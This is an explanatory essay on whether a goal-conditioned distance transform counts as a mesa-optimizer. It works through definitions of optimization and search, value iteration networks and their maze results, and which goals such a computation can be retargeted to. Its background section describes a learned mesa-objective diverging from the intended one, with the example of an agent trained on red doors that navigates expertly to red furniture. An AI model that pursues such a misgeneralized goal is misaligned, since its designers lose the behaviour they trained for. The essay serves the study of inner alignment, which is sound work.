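# Does a goal-conditioned distance transform count as a retargetable optimizer?

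## The question and the definitions it depends on

A distance transform is a computation that labels each cell of a map with its shortest travel distance to a goal cell. The goal gets the label 0, the open cells beside it get 1, their unlabelled neighbours get 2, and so on until every cell that can be reached without crossing a wall has a label. The finished set of labels is called the distance field. An agent at any labelled cell can reach the goal by repeatedly stepping to the neighbour with the lowest label.

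The computation is goal-conditioned when the goal is an input rather than fixed in the code. If the goal moves and the map stays the same, the same rule produces a different field and so a different route. Each cell takes its label from the cells next to it, and no list of routes is stored in memory, so the computation has little in common with a planner weighing alternatives, even though the resulting behavior looks like planning. On an open ten-by-ten grid, an agent that moves along rows and columns has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners. The distance transform writes 100 numbers and leads the agent along one of these routes without comparing any two complete routes.

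Whether a goal-conditioned distance transform is an optimizer matters little for a hand-written program. It matters more for neural networks, because a network that has learned to navigate may have learned something similar, and a well-known line of argument in AI safety depends on whether a trained network contains an optimizer.

### Training, and optimizers that come out of it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, changes them in small steps so that the outputs score better on a measure the programmers chose, such as errors on labelled pictures or reward collected in a game. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls the procedure the base optimizer and the measure the base objective. If the algorithm that training produces does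 some optimizing itself when it runs, the paper calls the model a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion by which it selects its outputs is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running such an algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Why would training produce such a thing? A model that has to cope with a wide variety of inputs can do better by searching for a good answer than by memorizing one for each situation, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the argument, and this applies to next-word prediction as much as to learning from reward. Hubinger and colleagues sketch a toy model of the same pull. Suppose the environment comes in $N$ versions, each needing its own policy, and the base optimizer has an amount $P$ of optimization to spend. Producing an algorithm that can do $x$ units of optimizing for itself costs $f(x)$. Each version then gets

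$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

The first term is the remaining tuning, which the base optimizer has to divide among all the versions, and the second is the work the algorithm does anew in each version it encounters. As $N$ grows, only the first term shrinks. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are questionable, and the assumption that the policies are completely distinct is surely too strong for mazes, which have a lot in common.

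The paper gives the example of a training environment that contains a single long maze. A program that lists every turn is long, while a general method for finding paths is short, so a training process that favours short programs might arrive at "a mesa-optimizer that can solve all mazes". The example treats a general path-finder as an optimizer without further argument. This report asks whether a distance transform, which is a general path-finder or close to one, counts as an optimizer.

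A mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, because the two only have to agree on the training data. An agent rewarded for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red, may learn to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and its training score will be the same either way. If it learned to pursue red things and is then placed among blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate expertly to the furniture. The worry about mesa-optimizers is largely that their competence will carry over to new surroundings while the intended goal does not. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers meant.

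### The 2019 definition and its four conditions

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition has four conditions, and a system can meet some without meeting the others.

The system itself has to search through a space of candidates; a search that a designer or a training process finished earlier does not count. The paper's definition includes outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar" as candidates, so on a map they could be whole routes or single next steps. The candidates have to get scores of some kind, so that some come out better than others. Finally, the objective behind the scores has to exist inside the system, not just in an observer's interpretation of its behaviour.

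A bottle cap meets none of these conditions. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did any searching involved. An observer could still assign the cap an objective, even if only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap, so the paper defines optimization by a system's internal structure rather than its input-output behaviour. Evan Hubinger explained his reason for this definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that when a model searches a large space and selects by some criterion, that criterion becomes "an objective of sorts" because so much selection has gone into satisfying it, so people had better like the criterion.

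This strict definition may exclude even humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the base optimizer. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans do not clearly qualify, because most of the optimizing they do is implicit. Abram Demski's example of a guided missile, in *Selection vs Control*, is closer to the distance transform. The missile uses a simple model of the world to track its target but steers by explicit formulae, without search (Demski supposes this, but is not sure it is true of real missiles). It would then lack a "goal" in the mesa-optimizer sense, although it represents an objective and works out how to achieve it. Anyone who thinks of the distance transform as a formula evaluated cell by cell will be tempted to classify it with the missile.

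The definition is also not sharp enough to apply mechanically. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. According to the wiki page *Defining optimization*, people in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, also feel that they know optimization when they see it but have not agreed on a formal definition. Researchers apply the concept anyway, sometimes in looser words. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which claims to have found a mesa-optimizer in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, describes a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. This description leaves out the search space and the scoring, the two conditions that make a distance transform hard to classify.

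### A goal goes in, a plan comes out

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2022) notes that people mean very different things by "search". Many picture what he calls babble and prune, which is repeatedly generating candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones. He defines general-purpose search much more widely, as any process that takes in a problem or goal specification, from a fairly broad range of them, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The range need not include every problem, since solving them all would be computationally infeasible.

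Wentworth's definition keeps the goal specification from the four conditions of 2019, as an input. It drops the space of candidates and the requirement that something inside the process scores them. Evaluating consequences still has a role, but as a test of whether the search process works. The test checks how well the finished plan does against the goal specification, and it need not be a step in the process.

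Wentworth illustrates the point with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, A* solves smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento or Portland, and builds a route from the solutions, rather than producing many complete routes and grading them. He also uses A* as his example of retargetability, because it accepts any start and end point. One commenter suggested that "general-purpose planning" would be a better name, because the process takes a goal and returns a plan. Wentworth declined because he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A* and notice how little they resemble babble and prune. People still dispute whether a process that enumerates no options should be called "search".

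Wentworth's definition puts little constraint on a program's inner steps. Consider three programs that each take a walled grid, a start and a goal, and return a shortest route. The first lists every possible route and measures them all, the second runs a distance transform, and the third looks the answer up in a prefilled table. They return identical answers, so a definition framed in terms of inputs and outputs has to treat them alike. The table would be too large to store, since a ten-by-ten grid has $2^{100}$ patterns of wall and open floor, about $10^{30}$, even before counting the goals, but the definition doesn't rule it out. Hubinger and colleagues exclude it in principle, writing that a model that stores a separate answer for each input "will never be a mesa-optimizer". A program can therefore pass Wentworth's test without passing theirs, and the distance transform sits somewhere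 between the program that lists every route and the one that only looks up the answer.

### Optimization as behaviour

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* drops the distinction between a thing that optimizes and a thing it acts on. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad surrounding region, even when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it still ends at the square root of two. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, as does a tree, which can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

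Flint measures such systems partly by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they survive and how large those disturbances can be, and partly by how far one can separate the engine of optimization from its object. He also has a physical notion of retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory registers can retarget a robot that moves a vase, but no change that small can retarget the ball in the valley.

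An agent following a distance field fits the definition. If it is pushed into any other reachable cell, it reads the labels there and continues to the goal. An agent could recover from the same pushes and reach the same goal by following arrows painted on every cell of the floor, based on a field computed in advance by a computer that has since been removed. No search would be taking place. Flint's retargetability does separate the two set-ups, since a new goal requires repainting the whole floor in this one but changing only a single input in the other. However, it doesn't describe what the computer does after the input changes, which is what the 2019 definition is about.

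In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) found that the behavioural definition is too broad when applied to the computation itself, as a test of whether the internal states converge on a small target. An image classifier, for example, accepts a huge range of pictures, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them down layer by layer to a probability distribution concentrated on one label. Many starting configurations lead to a few final ones, but hardly anyone would call this mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues had already named image classifiers as networks that, in general, have been optimized but do not themselves optimize.

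Flint lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces, in which the signal passes through the layers once, as an AI system that is *not* an optimizing system, so the example does not refute his definition. It shows that we can't turn a definition of behaviour into a definition of inner structure by keeping only the convergence. The labels of a distance transform also converge, and by the same reasoning this is almost no evidence about whether it searches. NicholasKees and janus return to the 2019 wording because, they argue, at least some things are clear cases of search, but they then report that on closer inspection "we don't even know what 'search' is".

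### What to test

Because the meaning of "optimizer" is unsettled, it makes more sense to check a computation for particular properties than to ask first whether it is an optimizer. The distance transform looks like an optimizer because of its retargetability, the ability to pursue a different goal when only the goal specification changes. For NicholasKees and janus, retargetability follows from generality, because a general-purpose search cannot have its target built in and must receive it as an input. But inputs differ in which goals they can express. An input that can mark a cell as the goal may not be able to express "get there without crossing the river twice".

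A method could accept any goal on one map and be useless on the next, so generality across environments is a separate property. It matters here because Wentworth refers to a "fairly broad range" of problems, and because of the argument that search is useful where situations vary. Testing it means changing the walls and then the move rule, which is the assumption about which cells an agent can reach in one step from a given cell, and at what cost.

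Option evaluation means generating candidate actions or plans and scoring them against an objective. The 2019 definition requires it, but Wentworth's does not. As the program with the table showed, detecting it requires examining a program's steps, not just its answers. A distance transform makes comparisons during the update, when it reads the labels of a cell's neighbours, and during the read-out, when a rule turns the finished field into a move. Whether either comparison counts as scoring an option depends on what the labels represent when they are compared, including while the field is still unfinished.

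## How a distance transform finds a route, by hand and in a neural network

The algorithm starts by giving the goal cell the label 0 and every other open cell the label infinity. Then it sweeps over the map repeatedly, and on each sweep it replaces the label $d(s)$ of every open cell $s$ by the rule

$$d(s)\leftarrow\min\Bigl(d(s),\ 1+\min_{s'\in N(s)}d(s')\Bigr).$$

Here $N(s)$ is the set of open cells that an agent can reach from $s$ in one step. The inner minimum is the lowest label among these cells, and the 1 counts the step. The outer minimum prevents labels from rising, so the goal stays at 0. Walls have no labels. The field is finished when a sweep changes no labels.

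For the read-out, the agent keeps stepping to the lowest-labelled cell in $N(s)$ until it stands on the 0.

### A ring of twelve cells

Take a grid of three rows and five columns in which the three middle cells of row 2 are walls. The open cells form a ring of twelve, and the agent moves along rows and columns but not diagonally. With the goal at row 1, column 4, the field develops like this (# is a wall):

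```
start          3 sweeps       5 sweeps       6 sweeps
∞ ∞ ∞ 0 ∞      3 2 1 0 1      3 2 1 0 1      3 2 1 0 1
∞ # # # ∞      ∞ # # # 2      4 # # # 2      4 # # # 2
∞ ∞ ∞ ∞ ∞      ∞ ∞ ∞ ∞ 3      5 ∞ 5 4 3      5 6 5 4 3
```

On each of the first five sweeps, the wavefront consists of two cells, one on each arm of the ring. On the sixth, it is the last unreached cell, at row 3, column 2, where the arms meet. A program that stops when a sweep changes nothing has to run a seventh.

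An agent at row 3, column 3 has a 6 on its left and a 4 on its right, so it steps right. It then follows the labels around the right-hand end of the wall and reaches the goal in five steps total, whereas going left would take seven. The agent can choose correctly before the field is finished. After four sweeps, the cell on its right already has its 4 and the cell on its left is still at infinity, so the agent steps right. After three sweeps, both cells are at infinity, so the read-out can't choose between them.

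At row 3, column 2, the finished field has a 5 on both sides. A shortest route starts in either direction, so the read-out needs a tie-breaking rule, such as a fixed order of directions.

Once the field is finished, an agent that keeps moving to a cell with a lower distance cannot get stuck before it reaches the goal. Every cell at a finite distance $d > 0$ has a neighbor at distance $d-1$, which is the next cell on a shortest route. A cell sealed off from the goal keeps the label infinity however long the program runs, so the field also shows which cells have no route to it.

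The count of six sweeps assumes that every cell reads the labels left by the previous sweep. A program can instead overwrite labels as it goes, so that one pass carries a number across many cells. Three passes over the ring, from the top left to the bottom right, then backwards, then forwards again, finish the field. After two passes, the cell at row 3, column 1 has the label 7 and the cell above it has 8, which are the lengths of the routes the long way around. The third pass corrects them to 5 and 4. The unfinished labels in this version are the lengths of real routes that are not the shortest.

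### From pictures to routes

Distance transforms began in image processing. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz (1966), in *Sequential Operations in Digital Picture Processing*, used one to separate elongated regions of digitized pictures from other regions. Their pictures were rectangular arrays of points, each with one of a finite set of values. *2D Euclidean distance transform algorithms* (Fabbri, Costa and colleagues, 2008) cites the 1966 paper for the general definition, in which the transform maps each pixel to its smallest distance from a region of interest.

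In a picture, these distances can pass through whatever lies in between because nothing has to travel along them, but navigation requires distances measured through open cells only. If we ignore the walls when labelling the ring, its bottom row becomes 5 4 3 2 3. An agent at row 3, column 3 then steps right onto the 2 and stays there, because the cells on either side are both labelled 3 and the cell above is a wall.

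Breadth-first search computes the distances that navigation needs by visiting cells in order of their distance from a starting cell. It keeps a queue of cells whose neighbours it has yet to check. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) credits it to a 1959 paper by Moore. If it starts from the goal, it gives every cell the same label as the sweeps, with less work. On the ring it takes twelve cells off the queue, while six sweeps recompute twelve labels each, or 72 in all. Sweeps make more sense on hardware that updates all cells at once, as a neural network layer does.

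In a preprint dated November 2026, He and Wu propose a theory of how brains plan, in which the planner is a wave that starts at the goal. Each open cell is a unit that is either silent or active, and the goal is active at time 0. A silent unit becomes active one step after a neighbour was active, unless it was active recently. Whenever a unit is active, it adds 4 to a stored number, which then shrinks by 1% per step. The unit cannot become active again until this number falls below 0.5, which takes about 208 steps.

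They prove by induction that the wave reaches each cell once, at a time equal to the cell's distance from the goal. A cell at distance $d$ has a neighbour at distance $d-1$, which was active at time $d-1$, and the cells behind the front are still blocked when the front passes. On the ring, the cell at row 3, column 2 becomes active at time 6. The agent then uses the fading numbers as its field. At time 7, the cell to the left of row 3, column 3 has 4.00, and the cell to the right has 3.92 because the right-hand cell was active earlier and has had longer to fade. The agent moves to the lower number, so it goes right again. The numbers put the cells in order of distance from the goal, although they are not themselves distances.

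The theorem is sound but not new, and He and Wu themselves identify the front with breadth-first search. They report shortest paths in all 1,000 test mazes of the Maze-Hard benchmark, each 30 by 30 cells, and in all generated mazes of up to 240 by 240. On Maze-Hard, their paths also match the benchmark's stored path every time, and they compare this 100% with 74.5% to 86.73% for recurrent networks trained by gradient descent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they wrote the spreading rule by hand, while the trained networks had to learn a method from examples. They used the training mazes only to fit the order of directions for breaking ties and to choose which end the front starts from. A correct breadth-first search finds a shortest path in every maze that has one, so a score of 100% mainly shows that the code works.

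In a control experiment, they extracted from the training mazes the local pattern that every correct path obeys: the path never enters a wall, each cell along it has two neighbours on the path, and each end has one. A network that settled into this pattern without a wave from the goal found a valid path in none of the test mazes. Both methods apply one local rule everywhere, but only the wave carries information about the goal to distant cells.

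### The same computation as value iteration

Value iteration is a standard planning algorithm from the theory of sequential decisions. Its setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of ending up in each state $s'$. The algorithm estimates each state's value, the largest total reward that an agent can expect to collect from there. In the form that Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, give, it repeats the update

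$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Bigr].$$

The bracket is usually written $Q_n(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

To get the distance transform, let every move succeed with certainty, so that the sum reduces to a single neighbour. Charge a reward of $-1$ for each step and set $\gamma=1$. Finally, make the goal an absorbing state, which means that its only transition is a loop back to itself with reward 0. For every other cell the update becomes

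$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_{s'\in N(s)}\bigl[-1+V_n(s')\bigr]=-\Bigl(1+\min_{s'\in N(s)}\bigl[-V_n(s')\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Writing $d_n(s)=-V_n(s)$ turns this into $d_{n+1}(s)=1+\min d_n(s')$, which is the labelling rule. The rule's outer minimum also includes the old label $d(s)$, but this only matters at the goal, where it has the same effect as the absorbing state. For example, a label of 6 at row 3, column 2 corresponds to a value of $-6$ there. He and Wu derive the same identity from a theory of the most probable paths to a goal. In the limit where only the best path counts, and when each step lowers the value by 1, the value of a cell is minus its distance.

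Value iteration usually starts from 0 everywhere instead of from minus infinity. On the ring this gives $V_n(s)=-\min(n,d(s))$, so after three sweeps every cell that the wavefront has not reached has the value $-3$. The field still takes six sweeps to finish. In a sealed room, the values fall by 1 on every sweep forever, whereas if they start from minus infinity they stay there. Without an absorbing goal, the values would fall forever across the whole map, because each step would still subtract 1, even at the goal. Tamar and colleagues require the discount $\gamma$ to be below 1, which prevents values from falling without limit. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) allows it to equal 1.

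As a labelling procedure, the distance transform's update takes the smallest neighbouring number and adds 1. The same arithmetic can be described as value iteration, which computes the value of every available action under a reward function and keeps the best. This matters for whether the distance transform is an optimizer, because we can't tell from the name we give the algorithm whether it evaluates options.

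### Value Iteration Networks

Tamar and colleagues noticed that a sweep of value iteration on a grid has the same form as two ordinary operations in an image-processing network, a convolution and a maximum. The convolution computes a weighted sum over a small window around each cell, using the same weights at every cell. Each set of weights produces its own map of results, called a channel. The second operation takes the maximum across channels at each cell. The researchers used this to build a value iteration network, or VIN, and trained it on grids with randomly placed obstacles, where an agent could move in eight directions.

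1. The input is two images of the map, one marking the obstacles and the other the goal, together with the agent's position. A small convolutional network turns the images into a reward map with one number per cell.
2. A convolution over the reward map and the current value map produces the Q-channels, in principle one for each action. The channel for moving north-west, for example, could have the weight $\gamma$ in the top left corner of its value window and zeros elsewhere, so that it picks up the discounted value of the north-west neighbour.
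3. At each cell, the network takes the maximum over the channels. The result is the new value map.
4. It repeats the convolution and the maximum $K$ times, feeding in the reward map afresh each time.
5. The read-out takes the Q-values at the agent's own cell and passes them through a final layer, which gives a probability for each of the eight moves.

Tamar and colleagues fixed much of this by hand: the grid, the 3 by 3 window, the reuse of the same weights at every cell and repetition, the maximum, the number $K$, and the read-out at the agent's cell. Training set the weights of the reward network, the convolution and the final layer. In these experiments the convolution had ten channels for eight moves, so the channels did not have to correspond to single actions. Each channel had nine weights for the reward map and nine for the value map, making 180 weights in the repeated part. The obstacles,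 the goal and the agent's position are inputs, and changing the goal changes only the second image. The designers therefore built in an input for the goal, and training determined how the network used it.

The network may not compute an exact distance transform. Its convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so it cannot block a move at one cell and allow it at another. Values can therefore spread through walls, and the network has to compensate by giving walls a bad reward. The goal cannot be absorbing either, because its transitions would have to differ from those of other cells. The number of repetitions is also fixed in advance, whereas the hand-written algorithm runs until nothing changes.

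Tamar and colleagues note that if the goal is $L$ steps away, the agent's cell gets no information about it in fewer than $L$ repetitions. A more general version of this limit, used by He and Wu, is that after $r$ rounds in which cells exchange information only with their neighbours, the start and goal cells have no information from more than $r$ steps away. Two mazes that differ only beyond that distance from both cells therefore produce the same answer, even if only one has a route. In the VIN experiments, the number of repetitions $K$ was 10 for 8-by-8 maps, 20 for 16-by-16 and 36 for 28-by-28. That is plenty for scattered obstacles, but a corridor that winds back and forth across a 28-by-28 map can be more than 350 steps long.

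One remedy in the paper is a hierarchical version, which first runs value iteration on a half-resolution copy of the map and then passes the coarse values to the full-size module. On the largest maps, this reduced $K$ from 36 to 16, and the success rate rose from 97% to 98.1%.

### How well the original network navigated

For the main experiment, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths on each and trained the network to imitate the moves along those paths. They compared it with two networks that had no value-iteration module. One was an ordinary convolutional network with five convolution layers, and the other was a fully convolutional network whose first filter spanned the whole map. A run on a new map succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

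| Map size | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The gap grows with the size of the map. On the largest maps, the VIN reached the goal much more often than the fully convolutional network, even though its moves differed from the demonstrated ones slightly more often (11% of the time, against 9%). Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN's errors fall on the less important parts of a route. Some may not be real errors. Where several shortest routes exist, as at row 3, column 2 of the ring, a network that picks a different one from the demonstration is marked wrong even though its route is just as short.

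Using the same rule on every sweep, as the distance transform does, made learning easier, so depth alone does not account for the result. When each of the $K$ repetitions had its own weights instead of shared ones, success on 16-by-16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, the drop was from 98.2% to 91.9%. Learning from reward instead of demonstrations was harder for both architectures. The VIN then reached the goal on 82.5% of the 16-by-16 test maps, and the convolutional network on 33.1%, even with twice as many training iterations.

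The VIN could also plan without a clean map. On overhead photographs of Mars, where slopes of 10 degrees or more counted as obstacles, it succeeded 84.8% of the time without ever receiving elevation data. A conventional planner whose obstacle detector was trained on the true obstacles succeeded 90.3% of the time. Planning helped less when the task was to follow links between encyclopedia pages towards a described target. Starting from the root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, and a network without planning succeeded on 1,025. Starting from random pages, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries, and the network without planning on 304.

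Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned reward and value maps for one sample grid. The reward was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else, which resembles a cost per step. The values peaked at the goal and sloped up towards it around the obstacles, something like a distance field. This is decent evidence of a planning computation, and more direct than a success rate, but it comes from a single map.

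A VIN can represent a correct distance field, but training does not guarantee that it learns one. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, shows a maze in which a VIN's values have a false peak right below the agent. The agent moves to the highest value nearby, as instructed, and gets stuck. A finished distance field has no false peaks. Ishida's own planner, CALVIN, assigned low values to walls in the same maze and had no false peaks either.

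### Two changes to the update

Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, changed how the update handles walls. Their network, VProp, computes for each cell a number $p(s)$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the neighbours' value passes into it, so an obstacle can block the spread of value by having $p(s)$ near 0. It can also represent an obstacle by a penalty, as a VIN does, and they found that this fails to carry over to larger maps. The ring shows why. From row 3, column 4 the route around the wall takes four steps and a route through it would take two, so any penalty above 2 keeps the agent out. If the ring is nine columns wide and the agent is directly opposite the goal, the routes take ten steps and two, and the penalty has to exceed 8. Their second version, MVProp, removes the option of a penalty by spreading only positive rewards. If the goal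 has reward 1 and all other cells have 0, its update away from the goal amounts to

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max\Bigl(v(s),\ p(s)\max_{s'\in N(s)}v(s')\Bigr).$$

With $p=0.9$ in every open cell, a cell at distance $d$ has the value $0.9^d$, or about 0.53 at row 3, column 2. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this is a distance transform in which each cell $s$ adds $-\log p(s)$ to the length of a route through it, and a wall adds an almost infinite length. When Nardelli and colleagues trained all three networks from reward, MVProp won on 100% of test maps at every size, up to 64 by 64. VProp's win rate fell from 94.4% on 16-by-16 maps to 53.2% on 64-by-64 ones, and that of their implementation of the VIN fell from 63.6% to 4.0%.

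Lee and colleagues instead made the update less like value iteration. They observed that a VIN is a recurrent network, one that applies the same layer repeatedly to its own output, but is unusual in storing only one number per cell and in taking a maximum over actions at each repetition. In their gated path planning network, they replaced the maximum with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit that learns what to keep in memory and what to overwrite, and gave each cell a memory of 150 numbers. On 15-by-15 mazes with moves in four directions, the best version produced shortest paths from 99.2% of cells, against 93.9% for the best VIN. With a much larger window of 11 by 11 cells, which lets information travel five cells per repetition, the LSTM version reached 93.0% in five repetitions. Lee and colleagues had expected the VIN's built-in structure to help when training data was scarce, but with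 10,000 training mazes the VIN scored 90.3% and the LSTM version 97.8%. They leave open whether the structure is unhelpful or only hard to train, since VINs were unstable and sensitive to random initial settings. Because a network without the maximum found shortest paths more often than one designed around it, success at mazes is poor evidence that a network runs value iteration.

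## The goal input: what the computation can be asked to do

To move the goal in the ring of twelve cells from row 1, column 4 to row 1, column 2, a program changes two starting labels. The old 0 becomes infinity, and the infinity at the new goal becomes 0. Six sweeps of the same rule then produce the field on the right:

```
goal at column 4      goal at column 2
3 2 1 0 1             1 0 1 2 3
4 # # # 2             2 # # # 4
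5 6 5 4 3             3 4 5 6 5
```

An agent at row 3, column 3 used to have the lower number on its right. Now it has a 4 on its left and a 6 on its right, so it steps left. Ten of the twelve labels have changed, but no rule or weight has. The agent's own cell is still labelled 5, so the agent can only tell which way to go by comparing the neighbours.

The computation is therefore retargetable, at least for this pair of goals. That doesn't establish much, since even a lookup table can take a goal as input. Knowing which goals the input can represent is more useful.

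### Goals that fit in the input

The simplest goal is a single cell, and the ring has twelve of them. A program can also start several cells at 0, for goals such as "get to any exit". Every cell then gets its distance to the nearest member of the set $G$ of marked cells:

$$d_G(s)=\min_{g\in G}d_g(s).$$

Here $d_g(s)$ is the label that $s$ would have if $g$ were the only goal. Twelve cells have $2^{12}-1=4{,}095$ non-empty subsets, and each subset gives a different field because the zeros are in different places.

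Many of the 4,095 goal sets produce the same behaviour. From any given cell, 2,048 of the sets include the cell itself, so the agent stays put. Another 1,536 include at least one of its two neighbours, so the agent takes one step. Only 511 sets require a longer walk, and every walk ends on one of the same twelve cells.

Value iteration accepts a wider range of inputs, because its reward map can hold any number in any cell. Suppose the goal is back at column 4 and the reward for entering row 3, column 4 is −4 instead of −1. From row 3, column 3, the step rewards now total −8 on the right-hand route and −7 on the left-hand route, so the agent goes left. A reward map can therefore represent the goal of avoiding a cell unless the detour is too long.

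A reward map can also rank destinations. Suppose columns 2 and 4 of row 1 are both absorbing. Arriving at the first gives a reward of 10, arriving at the second gives 7, and each step subtracts 1. From row 3, column 4, the first goal is six steps away and the second is four. The agent walks to the first goal, although it is farther, because 10 − 6 = 4 is more than 7 − 4 = 3.

These goals form a continuous family, but many are duplicates. For example, multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change any plan. The reward map also combines the destination with the penalty for travelling through each cell, which the distance transform keeps separate.

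A value iteration network receives its goal as an image, so its input can mark two goals as easily as one. The network may not handle two correctly, because its training only required it to handle one.

### Goals that need a bigger map

With both goals marked, the distance transform gives this field:

```
1 0 1 0 1
2 # # # 2
3 4 5 4 3
```

The agent walks to the nearer goal and stops there. "Visit both" is a different goal, and no labelling of the twelve cells can express it in general. Take an agent at row 1, column 3, between the two goals. The shortest way to visit both is to go one step left and then two steps right. The agent therefore has to leave row 1, column 3 twice, first to the left and then to the right. But the labels around it are the same both times, so the read-out sends it the same way.

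The standard remedy is to include the agent's history in the map. The map then has four copies of the ring, one for each combination of goals visited: neither, only column 2, only column 4, and both. Ordinary moves stay within a copy. A step onto an unvisited goal leads to that cell in the copy where the goal counts as visited. All cells in the "both" copy start at 0, and the usual rule labels the rest.

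The enlarged map has 48 nodes. The agent can never occupy four of them, because they represent standing on a goal without having visited it. Row 1, column 3 gets the label 3 in the "neither" copy. It gets the label 1 in the "only column 2" copy, where a step right reaches the 0, and in the "only column 4" copy, where a step left does. The agent can now leave this cell in different directions depending on which goal it has visited, because each copy of the cell is a separate node.

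The update rule is unchanged, but a programmer, or some other part of a network, had to work out that "visit both" requires remembering two yes-or-no facts, then build the copies and add the moves between them. The same method handles "get there without crossing the river twice" with one copy for before the first crossing and another for after, which contains no moves across the river. Visiting $k$ places requires $2^k$ copies, so visiting ten cells of the ring takes 1,024 copies and 12,288 nodes.

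Another method takes less computation, if a program outside the distance transform can edit the goal. The program erases each goal when the agent arrives and runs the distance transform again with the ones that remain. With two goals, this gives the shortest tour, because the leg between them has the same length whichever comes first. With three or more, always going to the nearest one can make the tour longer than necessary. In this method, too, the distance transform only ever receives "go to the nearest mark", because the instruction to visit every goal is in the program that erases them.

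"Take the longest route without visiting a cell twice" is worse, because the correct direction at a cell can depend on where the agent started. With the goal at column 4, an agent that starts at row 3, column 3 has to go left to row 3, column 1 and then up. An agent that starts at row 3, column 1 has to go right instead, because going up is the shorter route. No single field over the twelve cells can give both agents the correct direction at row 3, column 1.

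Rewarding each step instead of penalizing it doesn't produce the longest route to the goal. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, pacing back and forth forever gives a total discounted reward of 10, which is more than any route that reaches the goal and stops. Preventing this by copying the map would require a copy for every set of cells already visited, up to 4,096 of them. The rule would also have to look for the largest number instead of the smallest, and the distance transform has no input that makes that change.

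### Why a general search needs a target as input

NicholasKees and janus, who argue that a general search cannot have its target built in, also connect retargetability to modularity. Systems that survive a change of objective tend to be modular, meaning that their parts interact through only a few inputs and outputs. When parts depend on each other in too many ways, changing one breaks the others. NicholasKees and janus therefore expect a search algorithm that does not depend on a particular target and a separate module that supplies the target, and they suggest looking for both inside networks.

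The distance transform takes its target as a separate input, through the starting labels. But the argument is that general search implies a separate target, not the reverse. A program can take its target separately and still be able to do only one narrow thing with it.

They add that there is a reason for even a system trained on a single target to become retargetable if it breaks its problem into subproblems with their own targets. Someone planning a long trip has to book a flight and get to the airport. This part of the argument doesn't apply to the distance transform, because its subproblems all share the original goal. Each label is the answer for a route starting at that cell, and every route ends at the original goal rather than at an intermediate destination.

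The kind of target matters, as well as whether it is separate. NicholasKees and janus note that the target in A\* is a coordinate, which guides the search through an estimate of the remaining distance. In Monte Carlo tree search, a method for choosing moves in games by exploring possible continuations, the target is an evaluation function, which can favour any property of a position that a programmer can compute. The distance transform's goal input is much closer to the coordinate, which can only specify a place.

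### Would three objectives be enough?

A dispute about language models raised the question of how much retargeting an optimizer needs. Language models, which are built on the transformer architecture, can pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that make one simplified transformer layer process its data just as a step of gradient descent on a regression loss would. Gradient descent is an optimization algorithm, so some readers took the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice.

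The commenter nostalgebraist disagreed, arguing that the layer contains a formula that happens to be the gradient of the squared error. It can't compute the gradient of any other loss, so nobody could redirect it to one. If a system counts as an optimizer even when its objective can't be changed, then so does every program, just as an observer could assign an objective even to the bottle cap.

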